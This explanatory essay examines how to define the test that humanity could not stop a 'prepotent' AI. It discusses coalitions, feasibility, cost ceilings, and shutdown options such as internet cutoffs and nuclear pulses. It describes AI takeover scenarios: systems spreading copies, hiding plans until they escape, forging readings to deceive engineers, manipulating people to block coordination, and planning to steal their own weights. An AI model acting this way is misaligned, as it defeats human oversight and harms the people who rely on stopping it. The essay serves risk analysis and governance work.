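# Prepotent AI and how to specify the test that no coordinated human effort could stop it

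## What the unstoppability clause says and what it leaves open

Prepotent AI is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humans could not stop or reverse. Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced the term in their 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The English word "prepotent" means very powerful or superior in force. The report considers how 29 directions in AI research might each help or harm humanity's chances of survival.

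"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" defines prepotent AI without requiring superintelligence, Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. The paper argues that much narrower abilities might be dangerous enough. An AI might outdo the world's top scientists and engineers combined. It might copy itself and use up resources faster than people could react, much as a virus can kill a cleverer animal just by getting past its immune system. Or it might be so persuasive that nations hand over control of what they own. In each case, people would be unable to stop what was happening.

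A forecaster could ask when prepotent AI will first appear, and a regulator could forbid the release of any system that would become prepotent. Both would need a way to tell whether a system is unstoppable. That is hard because "nobody could stop it" is a claim about what would happen if people tried, and a serious attempt would give the answer too late to be useful.

### The two parts of the definition

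Critch and Krueger count an AI system or technology as prepotent only if its effects would be at least as significant as humanity's transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This condition roughly corresponds to the earlier idea of "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings about a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave versions that are easier to check, such as AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers. Taken literally, Critch and Krueger's threshold is higher than Karnofsky's, because it requires a change on the scale of everything humans have done rather than of one such revolution.

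"AI system" here covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. Thousands of programs belonging to rival companies could therefore be prepotent together even if no single program is.

The other part is the unstoppability clause, which excludes many AI systems that would be transformative. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch imagined an AI that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that the world gives up fossil fuels and the balance between states shifts. That AI would be transformative, but it would not be prepotent, because it would stop if everybody agreed not to answer the door.

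### The clause, phrase by phrase

Critch and Krueger call an AI unstoppable if "no concurrently existing collective of humans" could "reverse or stop" its transformative impact, even if all the members were "suddenly in unanimous agreement" that they should. Merely altering the impact does not count as stopping it.

"No collective" means that every group, including governments, AI companies and humanity as a whole, would have to be unable to stop the AI. Since the largest group is normally also the strongest, the test mostly comes down to what everybody could do together. But if even one company has a working off switch for its AI, that AI is not prepotent, even if nobody else could stop it and the company has no intention of using the switch.

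The phrase "concurrently existing" rules out adding up the efforts of different generations, but Critch and Krueger do not specify when the collective has to exist. If a change takes eighty years, the people alive at its start and those alive at its end are different collectives with different tools, and one might be able to stop the change even if the other could not.

The phrase "reverse or stop" applies to the AI's impact, not to the AI itself. If a program builds a network of factories that keeps running after someone deletes the program's last copy, the deletion has not stopped the impact. Conversely, copies might survive on disconnected disks long after their effects on the world have ceased. Being able to either reverse or stop the impact is enough, so an AI whose impact people can halt is not prepotent, even if they can never repair the damage already done.

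The most generous phrase in the clause grants humanity sudden unanimous agreement, so no one has to be persuaded or bargained with and no one holds out. Critch illustrates this with electricity in the Future of Life Institute interview. He thinks that if all humans decided today never to use it again, they could probably carry that out, with great difficulty, so even something on which modern life depends so heavily is stoppable in this sense. But the phrase does not also grant a plan, working telephones or extra time, so people who all agree but cannot reach one another might still lose.

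Critch and Krueger allow that people might still be able to channel or direct a prepotent AI's impact in some way after it is deployed, so this kind of steering does not make the AI stoppable. The line between altering a change and stopping it is less clear. Slowing a change by half presumably counts as altering it, but slowing it so much that it would take ten thousand years is harder to classify.

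### Looser wordings

On the web page for Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* (2020), Critch gives a shorter version, in which prepotent AI is globally transformative and "impossible or very difficult" to "turn off" through efforts that humans coordinate. He offers it as a rough gloss and sends readers to the report for the precise wording. The gloss is easier to remember, but it draws the line in a different place. "Very difficult" includes things that people could do with enough sacrifice. By Critch's estimate, giving up electricity would be possible but very difficult, so an AI equally entangled with daily life could be prepotent under the gloss but not under the definition. "Turn off" also shifts the focus from the AI's impact to the machine itself. Finally, the gloss makes coordination part of the task, whereas the definition assumes that people already agree.

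A forecaster might also paraphrase the clause as "no feasible coordinated human effort could stop it." Suppose a worldwide power cut lasting several months would stop a rogue system but also kill a great many people. People could physically do it, but few governments would order it, and many would have to do so at once. Calling the power cut infeasible for these reasons takes into account how much harm people would accept and whether it would be politically possible, both of which the original wording sets aside. There may be good reasons to consider them, but two people could then agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether it meets the test.

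Official language is loose in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible." Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where control could still be regained from those where it could not, and plans for them differently.

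### The strict reading and the practical reading

These wordings reflect two readings of the clause. The strict reading takes agreement among the relevant people and institutions for granted, so the only question is whether they could then stop the change. The practical reading counts only coordination that people could actually achieve, so disagreement and delay can themselves make an AI unstoppable. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of control in the governance of AI companies. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, while institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should.

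Critch and Krueger define prepotence strictly, distinguishing between people lacking the ability to stop an AI and failing to use it. Their separate term "extinctive" covers AI that leads to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. Critch's own examples do not always fit the strict definition. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes as prepotent an AI so socially skilled that it breaks up every attempt at coordination with whispers, threats and offers. Everybody wants it stopped, but nobody can stay coordinated long enough to do it. If we assume that people did reach a lasting agreement to stop this AI, it is not obvious that it would be unstoppable.

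Critch's later stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* show that the two readings can lead to different dates for when AI becomes unstoppable, perhaps years apart. Automated companies come to trade mainly with one another and gradually escape human supervision. In one version, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find no way to do so short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so no shutdown happens. On the practical reading, the companies are already unstoppable. On the strict reading, they are unstoppable only if everyone acting together, including the people who depend on them, still could not both overcome them and live without their goods. Later in the same story, all of humanity realises that the companies are working against its survival, but by then their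 facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. From that point, the companies are unstoppable on both readings.

### The moment an AI becomes prepotent

Critch and Krueger tie their definition to a moment they call a prepotent AI deployment event. It occurs when someone deploys a technology that is already prepotent, or when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. They treat either one as deployment because humanity's loss of control from then on may be much the same in both cases.

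An AI may become prepotent after release without any announcement. In one scenario, a group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, a second group publishes an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system learns of the algorithm and uses it to gain that ability. Neither group meant to build a prepotent AI. Because prepotence is defined relative to humanity, a war that destroyed resources or trust could also put an unchanged system beyond control. Developers might miss the change entirely, especially if the system's behaviour hid the full range of its abilities, and something like Critch's automated companies would have no launch date to check.

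Prepotent AI is the middle one of three nested categories, each of which leaves people with less power than the one before:

| Category | What people can still do after deployment |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Possibly stop or reverse the change |
| Prepotent AI | Possibly direct the change, but not stop or reverse it |
| Unsurvivable AI | Nothing that would prevent human extinction |

Every unsurvivable AI is prepotent and every prepotent AI is transformative, so the corresponding events can coincide but cannot happen out of order. Critch and Krueger usually call unsurvivable AI "misaligned prepotent AI", because they draw the line for misalignment at human survival. The definition of prepotence does not require the change to be harmful, and an unstoppable AI could, in principle, keep the planet habitable indefinitely. They doubt that this would happen without great care, because humans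 need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, and most possible future states of the Earth fall outside it.

This makes the middle event an attractive one to forecast, because it marks the loss of an ability, and the harm may come much later. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that people who plan careers around the arrival of dangerous AI should care about the point of no return, after which their work can no longer change much. He says this point may come years before any AI holds political power, and a project that produces results only after it is too late. Critch similarly describes an AI becoming unsurvivable "in the year 2085", meaning that the humans of that year are doomed, though they may still be alive.

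However, the point of no return and the prepotent deployment event fall on different dates. Kokotajlo's "we" are the people trying to reduce AI risk, a tiny part of humanity. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its laboratory, but rivals are about to build their own and nobody has time to convince them of the danger. It is already too late for his "we", but not on the strict reading, because the rivals could all agree to stop. He also accepts that influence may decline over several years, which would make any single date a simplification.

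### What a usable criterion has to settle

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The inability to stop something is relative in a similar way, so "humans could not stop it" remains an unfinished sentence until its author has filled in the details. Only then is there a capability threshold to look for, meaning the lowest level of AI capability that counts as unstoppable. The author of a criterion has to settle these matters:

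- Who belongs to the coalition, the set of people and institutions whose joint effort is under test, and how much agreement among them does the criterion assume?
- Where does the cost ceiling lie, that is, the greatest harm from the stopping measures themselves that the criterion allows?
- What counts as stopping the change, and how long is the window between the start of the event and the last moment at which stopping it would still succeed?
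- What is the defence baseline, the institutions, plans and protective technology that the criterion assumes humanity has?

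## Choosing whose effort counts and how much agreement to assume

An AI could be beyond the control of the company that built it and still be easy for a government to stop. What a criterion measures therefore depends on which coalition its author chooses and how much agreement the author assumes among the coalition's members.

### From one company to all of humanity

If the coalition is the developer alone, the criterion is whether the company can still switch the AI off. To do that, its staff would need to be able to reach every machine running a copy, so a single stolen copy might put the AI out of their control. Critch and Krueger also expect other groups to reproduce a powerful system's abilities soon after it appears, and outsiders to seek a share in controlling it. Even without a theft, then, the company might switch off its own system while the change that system started continues.

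A company's members may not act together. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder only if it is well enough organised and its members' aims are close enough, and they leave open how to tell when an institution meets these conditions. People who were never confident that their system would work may not have discussed how to use it, and may split over this once it works. A developer that could stop the system when united might be unable to do so during a fight between its board and its engineers.

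Counting a single state's effort adds courts, police, soldiers and authority over the power supply within its borders. The result then depends on the state chosen, since one country may be able to stop an AI that another cannot. A national regulator might want to know whether its own country could stop an AI. But RAND, an American research organisation, found that one country acting alone could not shut down the internet, so a single state probably couldn't stop an AI that had spread widely online.

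Suppose instead that the coalition is the handful of states with the most large data centres and the strongest armies. One government outside the group could defeat the plan by hosting the AI on its own computers, unless the group were ready to use force, which raises the question of what losses to accept. If the coalition included all governments, the AI would have no such refuge, and the criterion would measure what governments could do everywhere at once. That coalition would still leave out people whose skills no government controls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which Critch and Krueger give as an example of successful coordination, created and governs basic internet protocols without any formal hierarchy.

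A coalition of all humanity includes those engineers, along with the AI's customers, suppliers and admirers. With this coalition, the criterion measures what people could physically do if everyone did all they could to stop the AI. Under the original definition, this coalition usually determines whether an AI is prepotent.

Each of these coalitions contains the one before it, provided that the developer is based in the state under test and that state belongs to the powerful group. On the strict reading, adding members never makes a coalition less able to stop the AI, so the capability threshold rises or stays the same at each step. An AI that grows more capable would therefore pass the developer's threshold first and humanity's last, though it might pass them all at the same time. This makes a small coalition the better one to test for early warning.

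Under the practical reading, a smaller coalition can be stronger than a larger one. Five governments might agree within a week on something that eight billion people would argue about for decades. An author who takes this reading should test several coalitions and use the result for whichever does best.

It is also easy to switch from one coalition to another when using the word "we". Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, observe that people often say "we ought to" when they mean particular other people, such as the managers of a group. Similarly, "we could stop it" may mean that three companies and two governments could stop it, which offers little reassurance to people outside those groups.

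### AI tools, and people who are deceived or dependent

A test of whether humanity could stop an AI should count equipment such as ships and bulldozers, and there is no obvious reason to exclude software. AI tools are harder to classify, because a program that searches for rogue copies of an AI also makes its own decisions. The program might be a copy of the same model as the rogue AI, or run on servers that the rogue AI has already taken over. Under Critch and Krueger's broad definition of an AI system, a rogue AI and the tools used against it could be parts of the same system.

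A workable rule is to count an AI tool as part of the coalition's effort only if the members could direct it throughout the attempt and switch it off afterwards. Without the second condition, people might defeat one AI by releasing another that they couldn't stop, and the effort would still count as a success.

Even if everyone agrees to stop an AI, as the original definition assumes, some people may be deceived. For example, engineers at a power company might do nothing because they trust forged readings that show the AI has already left their grid. The author therefore has to say whether the test also assumes that people have accurate information. An AI that relies only on lies is stoppable under that assumption, but without it, lies can make an AI unstoppable even on the strict reading.

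People who depend on the AI for wages or medicine are an easier case. The strict reading includes them in the coalition and assumes they have agreed to the attempt, so their reluctance doesn't matter. They would still need medicine, though, and the harm to them counts against the cost ceiling. An author who leaves them out of the coalition also has to specify whether they would stand aside or defend the AI.

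### What it means for a coalition to be able

*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) gives a precise way to describe what a group can bring about. It represents the world as a set of states. In each state, every player chooses an action, and the actions together determine the next state. A coalition is "effective" for an outcome if its members can choose actions that guarantee it, whatever the other players choose. Pauly writes [C]φ to mean that coalition C is effective for φ.

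Stopping an AI would take many moves. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) is useful here because it defines a strategy as a rule that gives a player a move for every possible history of the game so far. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩◇φ means that each member of the group C has a strategy, and that these strategies together ensure φ eventually becomes true, however everyone else plays.

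Let H be all living humans, and let S mean that the AI's transformative impact has stopped or gone into reverse. The AI is one of the players outside H. It is then unstoppable if, for every coalition C within H:

not ⟨⟨C⟩⟩◇S

If a strategy works whatever the non-members do, it still works when they join. So it is enough to check the largest coalition:

not ⟨⟨H⟩⟩◇S

Replacing H with G, the set of people acting for governments, tests all governments instead. The formula then counts everyone else as an opponent who may act in whatever way would most damage the plan. That is a harsh assumption about hospital staff, for example. An author who tests a small coalition may want a milder assumption about outsiders, and would have to state it.

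The formula also counts an AI as stoppable only if humans can stop it whatever it does. Alur and colleagues illustrate this requirement with computer processors that share a memory. The processors may be able to cooperate so that one of them gets access, but this is weaker than a guarantee that it gets access whatever the others do. Under the formula, an AI that would shut down when asked, but has the power to refuse, counts as unstoppable. If cutting the electricity would work regardless, the AI cannot refuse, so it counts as stoppable. Critch and Krueger define prepotence by what would happen after deployment, so they would presumably not count an AI that reliably obeys as prepotent. An author who agrees should model the AI's expected behaviour instead of allowing it every possible move.

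A guarantee is a very high standard. Suppose an AI picks one of two data centres to run in each night, and people can cut the power to one of them each night. If they pick the right one, the AI stops for good. No fixed plan guarantees success, because the AI might be in the other building every time. The AI has no guaranteed way to survive either. But if people choose by tossing a coin, their chance of missing it ten nights in a row is only 1 in 1,024. Under the formula, this AI counts as unstoppable, although people would almost certainly stop it within a fortnight. A usable criterion therefore needs to require a probability of success, such as 90%, instead of a guarantee.

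The test also depends on how long the agreement lasts, which the original definition does not specify. *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions* (2020) points out that a group trying to enforce a condition over the entire future has to act as a permanent coalition, with the joint strategy as its members' "lifetime agenda". Keeping an AI stopped could require such a coalition if copies of it survive.

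### Having a plan and knowing what it is

A strategy can exist without anyone knowing what it is. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, describe a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She knows that a strategy for reaching prosperity exists, but she does not know how to reach it because she does not know which road to take. Naumov and Tao use the symbol S for the existence of a strategy and H for knowing how to carry one out.

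This distinction greatly affects which AIs count as unstoppable. Some sequence of commands that people could type into the world's computers would very likely disable a given AI, just as some combination opens any safe. If the existence of a strategy were enough to make an AI stoppable, hardly any AI would count as unstoppable. The claim that people could stop an AI is useful only if they could also find out how.

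In a large coalition, it is less clear who has to know the plan. *Representing Strategies* (2016) examines plans in which each member can follow their own part using only the information they have, even if no member can identify the whole plan. For example, the operators of a thousand power stations could each know how to shut down their own plant, and the joint shutdown would work even if none of them could describe it. But somebody would probably have had to fit the parts together beforehand.

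A group's know-how also isn't just the sum of what its members can do. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) proves that such addition fails in its model, where two subgroups' plans may take different numbers of steps and their joint actions may be impossible to carry out. For example, one team might plan to stop an AI by cutting the network while another plans to send a shutdown command over it. Each team knows how to do its own part, but they fail when they act together.

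When every player in these simplified models can see the whole state of the game, Alur and colleagues show that the time needed to check what a coalition can do is proportional to the size of the model. They also prove that no algorithm can settle every case when players have only partial information. Nobody has a complete model of the world to check, so the logic is mainly useful for stating a criterion clearly. A sensible wording would count a coalition as able to stop an AI only if its members could work out a plan and carry it out within the window, using what they know or could learn in that time.

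### Whether unwillingness counts as inability

Political philosophers have tried to define feasibility, mainly because many of them think people cannot have a duty to do what is infeasible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, but "could" is itself hard to define.

Brennan and Southwood reject two simple answers. Feasibility cannot just mean possibility, because no law of logic or nature prevents someone with no medical training from successfully performing brain surgery. It cannot just mean likelihood either. They describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Going is unlikely but perfectly feasible, since he would get there if he tried. They therefore propose that an action is feasible if the agent would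 have a reasonable probability of success on trying. For an AI, that gives:

probability of S, given that coalition C tries ≥ p

where the author of the criterion chooses p. This replaces the logicians' guarantee with something closer to what people ordinarily mean by being able to do a thing.

Estlund (2011) similarly argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack is possible, but even someone who has just done it doesn't have the ability to do it. By the same reasoning, one lucky shutdown of an AI would not prove that people had the ability to stop it.

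The main dispute is about people who cannot bring themselves to try. Estlund argues that being unable to will an action does not make someone unable to do it. A man who is too selfish to take his rubbish to the proper place is still able to take it there, and his selfishness does not excuse him. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, replies that this argument works only for people who do not make an honest effort. He imagines Claudia, who writes excellent prose and sincerely sets out to write a book several times, but despair and loss of confidence stop her each time. It seems right to say that she cannot write a book, although nothing outside her own mind prevents it.

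Wiens extends the argument to whole societies with an example close to the problem of stopping an AI. A ruthless dictator punishes dissidents and their families. Nobody knows that he would give up power if two percent of the population, about 500,000 people in North Korea, kept up a protest for a while. Maggie is typical of the two percent who most want him gone. Over several years she repeatedly resolves to confide in her husband or her closest friend, but each time, at the last moment, she is too afraid to speak. Wiens concludes that she is unable to join a protest and, because the others are like her, that the society is unable to build a democracy. Estlund defended his position in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

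Maggie's society can remove the dictator on the strict reading, which assumes that everyone has agreed to do it, but not on the practical reading. Many of the people who could bring the dictator down already want to, but they have no assurance that the others do too. If "unanimous agreement" changed only what each person wanted, they might all still stay at home. A strict criterion should therefore also assume that everybody knows that everybody has agreed.

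The phrase "if they tried" is also hard to apply to groups. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, argues that the main accounts of feasibility presuppose an agent, whereas many groups in politics are not agents. Humanity has no single will, and even if every person could do their part, they might not be able to work together as the plan required. "Humanity tries" therefore needs a more definite meaning, such as eight billion people starting at once on a shared plan, or each person doing what they can from their present position. The strict reading fits the first meaning, and Maggie's situation is an example of the second.

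*Which Limitations Block Requirements?* argues that no principled line separates limits on what people can know or understand from limits on their motivation. Estlund relies on such a line, since he lets only the first kind restrict what justice demands. The deceived engineers at the power company show why this matters here. If an AI exhausts and frightens people until they stop checking its claims, their failure to act is partly ignorance and partly lack of will. A criterion that excuses one but not the other would need a rule for cases that involve both.

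The philosophers ignore unwillingness partly for a moral reason, since otherwise people could escape a duty by not feeling like doing it. This reason doesn't apply to a forecaster, who isn't assigning blame. It matters more in a treaty or a law, where a government could declare an AI unstoppable to excuse its own inaction. Even Estlund, who goes furthest in separating ability from will, accepts that a proposal for actual institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will tend to behave, and an emergency plan is such a proposal.

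### An AI that keeps people divided

Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust to show that an AI could in principle become prepotent through social manipulation. They attribute the Holocaust largely to one man's influential language at a time of unrest. But their definition assumes a sudden agreement among everyone involved, and such an agreement would have ended the Holocaust. The example therefore shows that persuasion can do great harm, but not that the harm was unstoppable in their sense.

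Manipulation can still lead to prepotence if people hand over the means they would need to stop the AI. Suppose an AI persuades governments to let it run their power grids, arms factories and drones. As long as officials can revoke its access, or soldiers can retake the sites, universal agreement would be enough to stop it. On the strict reading, the AI becomes unstoppable once people no longer have the means to take these systems back, even if everyone agrees to try. If it only spreads quarrels and never gains control of anything, it remains stoppable however long the quarrels last.

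Critch describes an AI that breaks up every attempt at coordination. Whether it counts as unstoppable depends on how long people are assumed to stay in agreement. Lasting agreement fits the definition better than momentary agreement, because the assumption is meant to test people's power separately from their politics. If the AI can dissolve the agreement, the result depends on their politics again.

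Under the strict reading, however, a forecaster might have to record that prepotent AI never arrived even though an AI caused human extinction. This would happen if the quarrels continued until nobody was left alive, although people could have switched the AI off throughout. Critch and Krueger use the term "extinctive" AI for preventable extinctions, but they define it as a kind of prepotent AI. The term therefore covers cases in which people could not stop the AI's transformation of the Earth but could have survived it, and it leaves out this case.

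Chin and colleagues would call this a loss of control. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so a group that cannot agree on a goal has lost control, however much power its members have between them. Their definition is a useful second measure because it covers the disaster that the strict criterion misses.

### The case for counting politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent critics of the race to build superhuman AI, give the most direct argument for the practical reading in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. Today's AIs run in corporate data centres, and companies are reluctant to turn off AIs that earn them money. When companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, they did not take the models offline. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the companies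 dismissed each incident by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

This is evidence of how companies treat warnings, but weaker evidence of how they would treat an emergency. An AI that is too incompetent to escape may not be worth shutting down, and a company that ignores a laboratory result might act differently once real damage began. The argument is stronger if the early warnings are the only ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter AI to conceal its plans until it can run elsewhere, perhaps in a rogue state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Its operators might not notice until it was too late.

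Concealment also matters under the strict reading. If everyone agrees to stop, reluctance to lose revenue is no longer an obstacle, but copies on stolen computers remain. It helps to separate these two parts of the argument, since only the reluctance depends on which reading the author chooses.

The usual objection to the practical reading is that it mixes facts about AI with facts about politics. The same system could become stoppable after an election and unstoppable after a trade dispute, with no change in its code. Someone forecasting when prepotent AI will arrive would partly be forecasting diplomacy, so two forecasters might disagree even if they had identical views about the technology. This is a good reason to keep politics out of a measure of AI capability, but regulators still have reason to consider politics, because the ability to stop a system doesn't protect people who will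 not use it.

One way to keep the two kinds of fact apart is to treat agreement as something that takes time. On the strict reading, people can stop an AI if the time they need to act is shorter than the window. On the practical reading, they also need time to agree:

time to agree + time to act < window

The practical verdict then depends on an estimate of how long agreement would take, and readers can see that estimate and dispute it.

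The Montreal Protocol gives one such estimate. It banned the production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Critch and Krueger cite it as evidence that people can coordinate on a dangerous technology. Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Because this effort succeeded, it doesn't show how often such efforts fail. The 14 years also cover only the time until signing, and production continued after that.

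Suppose that people would need two years of work to stop an AI, and that the window is ten years. If they agreed at once, they would finish with eight years to spare. If agreement took fourteen years, as it did for the Montreal Protocol counting from 1973, they would need sixteen years in total, and the same AI would be unstoppable. They would have to agree within eight years to have any chance. A visible emergency might speed up agreement a great deal, and crisis exercises, in which officials rehearse an emergency, offer some evidence on whether it would. But the AI might try to talk negotiators out of an agreement, a difficulty that the comparison with the Montreal Protocol leaves out.

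## Choosing what costs people would bear to stop it

People who have agreed to stop an AI still have to decide how much damage they are willing to do to stop it. Closing one data centre costs its owner money, whereas cutting off the world's electricity for months could kill more people than most wars have. If only the power cut would work, whether the AI counts as unstoppable depends on how much damage the test assumes people would accept.

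Critch and Krueger's definition sets no limit on the harm people would have to bear to stop an AI. If they could stop it by living without electricity for a year, it is not prepotent, however many of them would die, as long as enough survived to finish stopping it. Someone writing a test may also want to set no limit, but should say so, because few people who read "humans could stop it" will think of a year without electricity.

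### The stopping measures in order of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control to cover cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher bases his plan for managing loss of control on this distinction. In the costly cases, he says, people need a plan for containment, neutralisation and recovery. In the impossible cases no such plan can help, so the useful work is done beforehand, to make recovery possible. He adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since people might live on indefinitely with little say over their future.

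An AI counts as unstoppable without a cost ceiling only if stopping it is impossible. With a ceiling, the term also covers cases where every measure that would work costs more than the ceiling allows. If "loss of control" includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly", a forecaster who treats it as a synonym for "unstoppable" implicitly sets the ceiling where "extremely costly" begins.

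Containment works by taking away what an AI needs to run. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and the power supply, and ranks them roughly by how much harm shutting each one down would do. He divides responses into three classes. Class 0 measures are local and disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by cutting networks or closing cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that rent out computing. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure over wide areas, and he expects them to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

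| Measure | Class | Who would suffer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to one data centre | 0 | Its owner and customers |
| Closing cloud regions | 1 | Businesses and public services that run on them |
| Restricting networks | 1 | People and firms in the area |
| Shutting down the internet | 1 | Anyone who relies on online payments, deliveries or messages |
| Shutting down power grids | 2 | Patients on electrical equipment, then everyone who needs water, food or heating |
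| High-altitude nuclear pulses | 2 | The same people, with damaged equipment and a risk of nuclear war |

Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between the classes are unclear. Harm also depends on how long a measure lasts. He expects even a few days without digital infrastructure to cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on it. A month without the internet might therefore do more harm than an hour without power.

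The damage people would have to accept to stop an AI would probably not rise smoothly from one measure to the next. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre has usually spread to many, so people would seldom get to choose between closing two and closing three. Class 1 measures also work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach. If it has moved to home computers, closing cloud regions would do damage without stopping it, and people would have to consider more damaging measures.

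### What one country could do alone

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined the more drastic measures. He considered only technical options that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. The options he examined were nuclear electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and AI tools built to fight other AI. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He also assumed an extreme scenario in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government.

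One way to shut down the internet would be to make the largest network companies stop carrying traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another would be to disable the root servers, which sit at the top of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more manageable because nine of the twelve organisations that run the servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are friendly countries. But the directory exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly.

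The remaining approach is to disconnect the physical links. Vermeer cites a count of more than 1,500 active internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. There are also more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. A partial effort could still cause serious disruption because a few sites carry a large share of the traffic, but the rest could move to satellites, links within countries and the private networks of large companies. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to matter.

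A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates how many detonations a worldwide effect might require by supposing that the pulses had to cover a tenth of the Earth's land, and that each detonation would strongly affect 100,000 km²:

10% × 150 million km² = 15 million km²

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

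Vermeer offers the figure of 150 detonations as an extreme, notional example, and it depends on the assumption that the pulses would cover a tenth of the land. Covering 1% would take 15 detonations, and covering a third would take 500. It is also uncertain whether 150 would be enough, because buildings weaken the pulse, many devices have some protection, and nobody can find out how well the attack would work without carrying it out. Vermeer thinks a pulse might disrupt power lines even if it left the computers in a data centre intact. The attack would then be an unusually destructive way of cutting the electricity, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake it for a first strike.

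Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more promising, though still speculative. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. These tools are hard to place on the scale, because a tool might do almost no damage or might itself escape control. Vermeer regards an off switch as optional for the first kind, since the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. A criterion limited to tools people can switch off afterwards would exclude a version without a switch.

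### Which obstacles agreement would remove

Vermeer is pessimistic about one country acting in a hurry. On the strict reading, everyone has already agreed to stop the AI, so some of his obstacles disappear. Nobody would need to persuade or coerce foreign network companies and root-server operators. Staff at each exchange point could disconnect their own equipment, so the thousands of workers needed would already be in place. Nuclear-armed states would know what an electromagnetic pulse was for and would have no reason to retaliate.

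If people agreed to stop the AI, they could also use the measures that Vermeer left out. Each data centre's owner could cut the power to their own building, and there would be much less reason to consider nuclear weapons. Vermeer expects that countries that had planned together could respond locally and quickly, with less damage than a single global measure would do.

Even with the cooperation of private cable owners, somebody would have to find and disconnect every link while the AI might be opening new routes through machines it controlled. An internet shutdown would also force the responders to organise the rest of the campaign without the internet. A pulse might leave them without computers, telephones and power while the AI kept working through shielded robots. Vermeer's condition for using pulses is that they weaken the AI's ability to threaten people more than they weaken people's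 ability to fight back.

His findings therefore don't establish whether such an AI would be unstoppable on the strict reading. He doubts that people could disable every exchange point and cable, even with very optimistic assumptions about international cooperation, and that doubt would still apply if everyone agreed to try. But people who all agreed could shut down most of those links by cutting the electricity that runs them. The question would then mainly be whether they could bear the consequences, rather than whether any measure would work.

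### What shutdowns have cost so far

Iran's government cut about 90 million people off from the global internet for 88 days in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked the country. It was the longest nationwide shutdown in recent history, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). Independent Persian reported that NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, estimated the direct losses at $37.35 million a day, or about $3.29 billion in all. According to the Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026), a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct losses at $30–40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice as large. The communications minister said about 10 million people had jobs that depended on being connected. An economist told DW that online businesses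 had lost 50% to 90% of their revenue.

Direct and indirect losses from Iran's internet shutdown total roughly $110 million a day, or a little over a dollar per person. At that rate, a shutdown affecting eight billion people would cost about $10 billion a day. The true figure would almost certainly be much higher, because Iran kept a national network running, and senior officials and some professions kept access to the global internet. Banks and suppliers in other countries were also still online, and people in richer countries have more income to lose.

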